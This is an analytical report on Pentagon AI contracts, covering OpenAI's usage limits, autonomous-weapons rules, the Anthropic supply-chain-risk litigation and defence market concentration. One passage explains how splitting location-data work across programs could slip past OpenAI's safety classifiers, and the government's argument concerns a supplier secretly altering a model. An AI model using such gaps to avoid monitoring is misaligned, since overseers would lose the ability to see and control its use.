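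OpenAI's original terms were weak on surveillance. They banned "unconstrained" monitoring of private information, but officials could have argued that a project with a defined purpose is constrained and that data on sale isn't private. The addition of 2 March addresses both arguments by forbidding the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. This limit seems to go further than the law, and it is the most valuable one in the published terms.

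The remaining loophole is that OpenAI's new terms apply only to "deliberate" tracking. Officials could claim that they were studying a foreign government and caught Americans in the data by accident. That claim would be hard to believe about a project that set out to match residents to their addresses, but easier to believe about a larger project overseas. Warren asked whether the eight agreements permit such "incidental" surveillance. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not run the project on OpenAI's models without a separate agreement.

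| | Any lawful use only | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's terms since 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the profile allowed? | Probably, if officials state a foreign intelligence purpose | Probably not, though "mass" is open to argument | No, unless the tracking was unintentional |
| Who might notice? | People inside the government | People inside the government, or a contractor | People inside the government, OpenAI's classifiers or its cleared staff |
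| What could the supplier do? | Object if it thought the use unlawful | End the contract | Block the request or end the contract |

#### Would anyone notice?

OpenAI's classifiers give it a better chance of noticing than Anthropic had, but they might miss this project. A request to group device numbers by their usual position at night looks much like a request to plan routes for delivery vans. If the office matched the addresses to names in another program, nothing the classifier processed would show that the devices belong to Americans. Analysts often divide their work this way, so this could happen without anyone trying to hide anything.

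The people on the list are the least likely to find out, because the data came from apps they agreed to use, the work is on a classified network, and nothing happens to most of them. If OpenAI did block the request, the office could try a supplier with looser terms. A statute restricting bought data would apply whichever supplier the office used.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Congress has not banned lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon have performed well under realistic conditions. US Senator Gallego (2026) says the directive also limits where such weapons operate and requires a way to stop them.

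With some exceptions, senior officials oversee autonomous weapons from development to use. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through this process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A commander can also exercise judgment without controlling individual strikes. For example, a commander might order a group of drones to destroy every tank in a valley during the next hour, while a model decides which vehicles are tanks and which drone attacks each one. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but no human approves the individual strikes.

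The directive might allow this if the system had passed its tests and reviews. A supplier whose contract had only an any-lawful-use clause would have no grounds to object. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare seems to forbid the attack, but the parties could disagree about that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people often confuse it with related terms. The Pentagon could argue that a human who chose the valley was directing the attack.

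OpenAI's public red line would rule it out, but its contract might not. The contract bans OpenAI's models from directing weapons independently only where some rule requires human control, and the directive asks for appropriate judgment, which may not mean human control. OpenAI's main reassurance is its argument that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only contract doesn't provide.

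That argument is good for a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a drone with a working data link, which could send pictures to a model in a data centre and receive targets in return. OpenAI would then depend on its safety software and staff to notice such use. They might have a better chance than in the surveillance example, because requests to choose targets are easier to recognise than requests to sort location data.

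#### Who can change the rule?

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without Congress, and Trump told it in a June memorandum to do so within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Gallego feared that a rapid revision would shorten testing or reduce the human role. A change could make sense, though, because the 2023 text predates the military's use of frontier models. Hegseth's January strategy also gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the power to waive requirements that are not in a statute. The directive is not a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive its safeguards.

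In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the directive's review process into law. It was part of the annual defence bill, and the Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association lists several requirements that are more exact than "appropriate" judgment:

- human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down
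- the system must keep records of how it selected its targets
- the Pentagon must collect data on failures and near misses
- no AI may take a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The draft largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of these weapons, and it was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. It also gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds, so the new duties could go mostly unfulfilled. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the whole defence bill on 8 December, but the bill was not yet law.

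### What the companies had promised before

The labs' earlier promises were broader than any of these contract terms. OpenAI's 2018 Charter committed the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed those pledges in February 2025.

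When OpenAI dropped its ban, it said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency protect widely used software from hackers. It kept a rule against using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, and another senior executive, James Manyika, cited global competition as a reason for Google's change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

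By 2026 OpenAI was making the broader argument, in its post on the Pentagon deal, that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adding AI to their own systems. OpenAI also hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the laboratories, and had asked the government to try to resolve its own dispute with Anthropic.

These are serious reasons for working with a military. A ban on all military use would have stopped OpenAI from doing Pentagon-funded work to protect hospitals' software. But the example that justified the 2024 change was defensive, while the 2026 agreement covers all lawful purposes apart from the stated exceptions. Using a model to recommend targets for a human to approve would not obviously cross any of OpenAI's three red lines.

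Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the red lines came long after the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. Her criticism also applies to Anthropic, which signed in July 2025 like the others. "Autonomous systems" is a vague phrase that can cover software for scheduling repairs as well as weapons. Still, the companies accepted it before they had told the public which uses they would refuse.

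A company can also withdraw a public principle more easily than a contract term. Google could delete its weapons pledge on its own, but a company needs the Pentagon's agreement to change a contract. However, anyone can read a public principle and notice when it is removed, as journalists did with both companies. The public has seen only excerpts of OpenAI's contract for the classified networks and would probably not know if the parties changed the rest.

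## Can the government punish a supplier that sets limits?

After Anthropic refused to drop its last two usage limits in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. One court has since held that the government illegally punished a critic, while another has held that the Pentagon lawfully protected its supply chain.

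### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with the talks about GenAI.mil, in which Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He wrote in January that the limits reflected what the company knew about its models.

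The two sides were less polite in public. Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in January and discussed them with the New York Times on 12 February. Reporters found out about the talks and quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

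Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act can force a laboratory to drop its usage limits. The law firm Willkie's client note, *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), said the act could "theoretically" have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. The firm regarded the designation, though unprecedented, as a step back from such compulsion.

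Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

### The measures against Anthropic

Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

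A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer letters from civilian customers.

The Pentagon produced its legal justification after the announcement. Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, one business day later. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That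 same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic, which needed to prove harm, estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then a court had blocked most of the measures.

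### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March.

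The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar words. Under § 3252, the risk is that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The list in § 4713 adds extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead. It covers manipulation that would "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how a product operates. "Subvert" nearly always implies bad intent, but a person can manipulate a spreadsheet innocently.

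The early rulings favoured opposite sides. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that court weighed financial losses to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

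### The California ruling: retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that it had tolerated Amodei's public statements on AI safety for years and had acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. It also pointed out that it kept negotiating after his 26 February statement, which would be odd if it wanted to silence him.

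Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in Anthropic's terms from the start and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance while those terms were in force. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public. Officials then attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in their announcements, and Michael cited the company's dealings with the press in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and might have quietly signed a deal afterwards.

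The second violation was of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The government had publicly labelled an American company a danger to national security and barred it from federal work without first telling it why or letting it reply. An emergency can justify skipping these steps, but Lin found no evidence of one. A reply could have corrected the Pentagon's false belief that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery.

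The third violation was of § 3252 itself. Lin read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, which would exclude a company's open insistence on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped the law's safeguards. The law required him to decide that less intrusive measures would not work and to tell Congress which ones he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees named none. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael supplied one instead, although he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

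The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes.

Lin ruled for the government on some points. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and cleared several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

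### The Washington ruling: a lawful exclusion

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had enough support for treating Claude as a national security risk, and that judges owe the department "more deference" on such questions.

#### Do "manipulate" and "deny" require bad intent?

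The outcome depended on how the court read the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that they appear in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that the list as a whole describes what hostile states and other bad actors do. The majority instead gave the verbs their ordinary dictionary meanings, under which to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow".

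Under those definitions, the argument goes, Anthropic's contract controls what the Pentagon may do with Claude, and if Anthropic enforces it, the company declines to allow some uses. On this view, Anthropic therefore poses the risk that the law describes, whatever its reasons. CCIA quotes the majority's summary that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

The text gives this reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. "Extract data", for instance, describes an act without mentioning a motive.

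Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation and reached the opposite result. In her view, the law targets "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she found support in the law's history, which concerns hostile states, not contractors that openly enforce their terms.

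Henderson's best argument is that the majority's reading would stretch a law about uncertain threats to cover every supplier whose terms the Pentagon dislikes, which is a strange result for Congress to have intended. On that reading, a contractor that is able and willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses more than a risk of manipulation, because it is certain to manipulate the product simply by keeping to its contract.

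*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. I find Henderson's reading more convincing for that reason, although the wording alone doesn't settle the matter.

#### Speech and unpredictability

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

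At the hearing in May, Katsas had also worried that Claude was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every frontier model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why only Anthropic was excluded, though it might be a good reason for the Pentagon to test AI carefully.

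### The two rulings compared

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Does a supply chain risk require bad intent? | Yes; the law concerns covert, hostile acts | No; the supplier's conduct is enough |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No; Anthropic had no chance to reply first | Yes; the secretary could act at once |
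| Deference to the Pentagon | Some, but it must show a real basis for its fears | More, because the subject is national security |
| Result | Designation and related orders unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Each court ruled on a different designation, so both rulings can stand, but their accounts of the government's motive conflict. The best evidence for the Washington court's account is Hegseth's ultimatum. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused the term, Hegseth said what would happen if Anthropic refused it, which suggests that a quiet refusal would also have led to a designation. Lin's account is best supported by the breadth of the measures. A dispute about military contract terms doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for civilian work.

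Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears. The government had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defence, nearly reached a deal with Anthropic, and later sought access to Mythos. It would not do this with a company it suspected of sabotage, because it could not trust a saboteur to honour a contract.

The evidence that Lin found damaging makes more sense if officials feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude. A tool can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable, and a contract without limits would solve that problem. The evidence is therefore weaker against the Washington ruling, which treats withholding as a supply chain risk in its own right. But that fear still doesn't justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

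### What is in force now

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Blocked for most of the agencies that Anthropic sued |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity by military contractors | Unlawful; the government concedes it had no basis in statute |
| Designation under § 3252 | Unlawful |
| Designation under § 4713 | In force |

The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own purchases, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, noted that the § 4713 notice covers only Pentagon procurements but applies to all subcontractors, and to products in which the information technology is only embedded or incidental. A small firm several steps down the supply chain might have to check whether its software contains Claude, though it can still use Claude for its other customers.

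#### Appeals and the rehearing petition

On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the Washington ruling. An appeal of Lin's final judgment would go to the same court. Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction by even seven days, because the government had complied with the preliminary one for five months and had shown no harm from it.

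On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's. The former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

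The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, and the September ruling stands until it acts. Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the full court could still rule for the government after a rehearing.

### The government's best case

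A military needs to know that its tools will work in a war. In early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude for its classified AI work, and the country was about to go to war with Iran. Such a supplier has great influence over a customer that cannot quickly replace it. Suppose that, in the middle of an operation, Anthropic decided that a use of Claude amounted to lethal autonomous warfare and ended the contract. Even if Anthropic had read the contract correctly, soldiers might lose a system that their plans relied on.

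The usual safeguards against a bad supplier are also weaker with AI. An engineer can measure a steel plate's thickness, but nobody can read a model's weights and find every tendency its maker trained into it. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". There was no evidence that the company had done so or planned to. But Anthropic openly trains its general-access models to refuse some requests on moral grounds, so it isn't absurd to ask what else training might change.

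Ending the Pentagon's own contract with Anthropic would also not have removed Claude from military systems, because much of it arrived inside other contractors' products. The government told Lin that its normal purchasing powers did not deal well enough with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a reasonable argument for an exclusion that covers subcontractors. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

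The last question is who should decide. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer, whose America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought she gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on.

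### Refusing to buy and barring others

Anthropic replied mainly that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch. It did not ask any court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. Customers ordinarily switch by canceling a contract or letting it end, but Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked security law.

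If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, Anthropic loses one customer, which is a normal risk of doing business. If the government also forbids its contractors to deal with Anthropic, it uses its power over thousands of other firms to increase the penalty. Lin called this a "secondary boycott". Most of those firms had no part in the dispute, and many would drop Claude rather than risk a military contract worth far more to them.

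The choice between selling without limits and not selling at all may also be too simple for an existing contract. Thayer objects to a company that embeds itself in military systems and then keeps a veto. But the department knew about the two limits when it built Claude into its systems, and it later asked to change them. It had good reasons to want the change, but Anthropic hadn't lured it into dependence and then added conditions.

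#### How far did the ban reach?

The Justice Department defended a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. In March its lawyers argued to the D.C. Circuit that the § 4713 designation was limited in scope, according to *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* (Lyskawa, 2026). They told Lin that the § 3252 designation excluded Anthropic only from purchases for national security systems, and conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. They asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the power to order it.

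That concession formally protects Anthropic's other business, and it is probably the most secure part of the company's victory because the government did not defend the wider ban. The concession may not reassure a cautious contractor, though. Hegseth never withdrew his post, and at a hearing in March a government lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it. The Pentagon also has wide freedom to choose its contractors. Lin observed that it could enforce the ban "quietly" by giving future contracts to firms that avoid Anthropic, and a losing bidder would struggle to prove why it had lost.

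Willkie, a law firm that advises contractors, could not rule out that the Pentagon might threaten other companies for working with Anthropic, even on unrelated business. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that after the September ruling, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with separate military and civilian teams may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody on the military side has used it.

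### What the rulings mean for the next refusal

If Lin's approach prevails, the Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, but a supplier that refuses a use of its product would risk little more than losing the contract. The protection would be strongest for a company that argues in public, since a retaliation claim requires protected speech. A company that refuses quietly could still rely on Lin's reading of § 3252 and on its right to a fair procedure.

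The Washington ruling makes refusal much riskier. A supplier that refuses openly and with honest motives may be excluded from every Pentagon contract and subcontract for the refusal itself. The secretary still has to identify a national security risk, and a court can review that finding, but with great deference.

OpenAI's contract shows how much discretion this leaves the Pentagon. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can use its own safety software to block a Pentagon request, so by the majority's definition of "deny", it seems to pose at least as great a risk. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's. Whether a supplier is treated as a partner or a supply chain risk therefore depends largely on whether the department considers its limits reasonable, and the department can change its mind after signing.

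Technology trade groups see a threat to all their members. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed with three other groups, including CCIA, argued that the government may not use a security finding as a pretext in a disagreement over commercial terms. It also warned that skipping the established procedure would destabilise government contracting. After the ruling, CCIA wrote that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. These groups represent companies that want to sell to the government on favourable terms, so their objections are partly self-interested. But retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google had less to gain, and they raised similar objections in support of Anthropic in the Washington case.

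The trade groups may overstate the effect on ordinary software. The Pentagon has little reason to call a company a security risk for limiting the number of users on a licence, and doing so would drive away suppliers it needs. The danger is greatest for a supplier whose limit matters politically, as with surveillance or weapons, and whom the Pentagon can readily replace.

A laboratory can avoid military work from the start, which both Lin and Thayer accept as its right. It can negotiate limits before the Pentagon depends on its model and hope that later officials respect them. Or it can sell without limits and rely on the law to prevent abuse. The September ruling makes negotiating limits less attractive, although that is the option that lets a company supply the military and still object to particular uses.

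## Has government business entrenched a few firms?

A company is entrenched when rivals with a better or cheaper product still can't take its place. Critics say that Pentagon contracts entrench the first few laboratories to win them. The evidence of entrenchment is weak for the companies that make models, one of which lost nearly all its classified work within months. It is much stronger for the companies that supply the platforms and clouds that the models run on.

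### Ceilings, obligations and revenue

Each of the four agreements announced in July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, but the government has committed far less than that to OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement began on 16 June 2025. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. The total was still $2.0 million on 31 March 2026, although by then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov lists that potential value as about $2 million but also repeats the $200 million figure from the Pentagon's announcement.

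According to HigherGov, OpenAI also has an agreement with US Cyber Command, which obligated $3.5 million in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. That brings the total to $5.5 million. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* put the company's annualized revenue in June 2025 at $10 billion, or about $5.5 million every five hours.

The real total may be higher, since these records may omit classified work and anything the Pentagon has committed since March. There seem to be no comparable public figures for Anthropic, Google or xAI. But even the full ceiling would be little money for a leading laboratory. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) compared Anthropic's $200 million with its annual revenue of $14 billion, a ratio of 1.4%. In October 2026, when it filed to go public, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Channelchek's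 *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*.

A supplier's AI agreement is a poor guide to how much it depends on the Pentagon if it also sells the Pentagon other things. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was among the top 40 defence contractors in 2025 because of its satellite contracts, and was the youngest company in that group. It therefore has much more to lose from a quarrel over AI than just xAI's contract.

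A defence contract can also be worth more than the Pentagon pays for it. It can lead to work for other parts of the government, and it signals to commercial customers that a product is safe and trustworthy, according to a Reuters report, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Losing the Pentagon's approval can have the opposite effect. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks generously in such filings, so the warning shows only what Anthropic thinks could happen.

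### Where the larger sums go

Much more money goes to the companies that connect AI to military data and weapons. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, traced it through procurement records for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that wants stronger checks on military AI. They found that the traditional contractors still dominate defence spending as a whole:

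| Company | Defence revenue, fiscal year 2025 | Main defence business |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | Aircraft and missiles |
| RTX | $35 billion | Missiles, sensors and engines |
| Anduril | $912 million | Autonomous drones and surveillance systems |
| Palantir | $903 million | Data analysis and command software |

Together, Anduril and Palantir received about 2.4% as much as Lockheed, but they are growing quickly. Palantir's defence revenue was $15 million in 2011, and Anduril's was $27 million in 2019. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's revenue grew by 143% and Palantir's by 54%.

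Fast growth from a small base is not evidence of entrenchment, and may even show that newcomers can break into a market that a few old firms have long controlled. The figures also cover everything these companies sell to the Pentagon, so they do not measure each company's share of the military AI market. Part of that market is secret, because the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may classify what they spend on AI.

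The Army's dealings with Palantir are better evidence of entrenchment. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with the company into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Combining contracts can get the Army a lower price, but it also gives rivals fewer chances to bid. The Pentagon also plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on Palantir's Maven Smart System, almost three times the original budget.

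Cloud computing is another large market with few suppliers. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to build and run its cloud, under a contract worth up to $9 billion. It had awarded about $1 billion of this when Toh and Ayoub published their report in March 2026. All four companies were among the eight that joined the classified networks in May 2026. Two others, OpenAI and SpaceX, also had earlier Pentagon agreements, so at least six of the eight were existing suppliers.

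That pattern fits the claim of entrenchment, but it also has a more innocent explanation. These companies own many of the data centres and models the Pentagon needs, and a list without them would have had too few capable suppliers.

Toh and Ayoub worry that military AI will "end up replacing one form of market concentration with another", but one of their own examples counts against this. Microsoft had an Army headset contract with a very high spending ceiling, but the Army reassigned it to Anduril after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype.

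### What a newcomer has to get past

Security approval is probably the slowest barrier. Anthropic waited 18 months for its top secret clearance, and a laboratory can release several generations of models in that time. The company met the Pentagon's requirements for classified use in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It still had no rival on the classified networks in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

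Being first gave Anthropic more than a year without competition. Its rivals' choices may explain part of the delay. Google, for example, ruled out work on weapons until February 2025.

A company that has worked for the government also has a performance record that can help it win later contracts. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI, describes the reports that officials write on each contractor at least once a year. Officials who award later contracts treat past performance as one of the most relevant factors. A start-up has no such record, and it can't use the Freedom of Information Act to see its rivals' reports. These reports are part of ordinary federal purchasing, so they probably matter less for a prototype agreement than for a standard contract that follows.

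The test data and plans the Pentagon shares with existing suppliers probably help them most with specialised military tasks, where a general-purpose model may do badly without suitable examples.

The ban on Claude gave some smaller firms an opening. Stone reported that generals, combatant commands and investors were suddenly calling defence AI start-ups such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Second Front, which helps other companies meet the requirements of secure Pentagon networks, described a "massive increase in demand". These companies benefit from reporting high demand, and a request for a demonstration may not lead to a contract. But the calls suggest that officials were willing to look beyond the largest laboratories.

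### Production work without a second competition

The winner of a prototype competition can get the production work without competing again, so a $2 million prototype could lead to a contract worth hundreds of millions.

Since 2023, when the Pentagon changed its purchasing rules to match a new law (DoD 2023), it has been able to award a follow-on production contract without a new competition even if it never told the original bidders that production work might follow. A rival that ignored the first competition because it looked small might find out too late that it could lead to production work. HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 agreement as competed, so OpenAI could qualify for such a contract once the prototype is complete.

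A sensible reason for the rule is that a company shouldn't have to wait a year for a new competition while soldiers go without a working system it has already built. The rule also gives companies more reason to invest in prototypes that lose money.

Rivals have limited means of objecting. Oracle protested to GAO, Congress's auditor, about a follow-on agreement that the Army had given to REAN Cloud. As PubKGroup explains the case, GAO does not review challenges to such agreements themselves, because they are not procurement contracts, but it will consider a timely complaint that an agency has misused its power to make them.

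Nobody knows how often prototypes lead to production, because many programmes move to a standard contract for production and the Pentagon does not track which standard contracts began as prototypes. In fiscal year 2024, it obligated more than $16 billion under prototype agreements and $2 billion under production agreements of the same flexible type, according to GAO. The $2 billion excludes production under standard contracts, so the two figures do not show how much prototype work reaches production.

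GAO wanted the missing data to judge whether prototypes give soldiers useful equipment. The same data would show how often the first winner keeps the work. It isn't even clear whether any of the laboratories' classified-network agreements of May 2026 are follow-on awards.

#### Prices

Entrenchment costs taxpayers most when a sole supplier can set its own price. A 1962 law addresses this by requiring some contractors to certify their cost and pricing data. Toh and Ayoub describe how Congress has weakened it. The requirement once applied to contracts above $100,000, but by 2025 the threshold was $10 million, and nontraditional defence contractors are now exempt. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as having nontraditional participation.

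The Pentagon would rather rely on competition to control prices, and says the paperwork slows contracts. Relying on competition is reasonable while several laboratories offer similar models, but it gives much weaker protection against a supplier that has no close substitute.

### The replacement of Claude

The removal of Claude in 2026 tested whether the Pentagon could stop using an established supplier. Before the ban, a senior administration official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government uses, which would make an abrupt switch harder.

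On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, estimated the Pentagon would need more than a month just to begin moving its operations in Iran to other models. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Corps would not use Claude within Maven.

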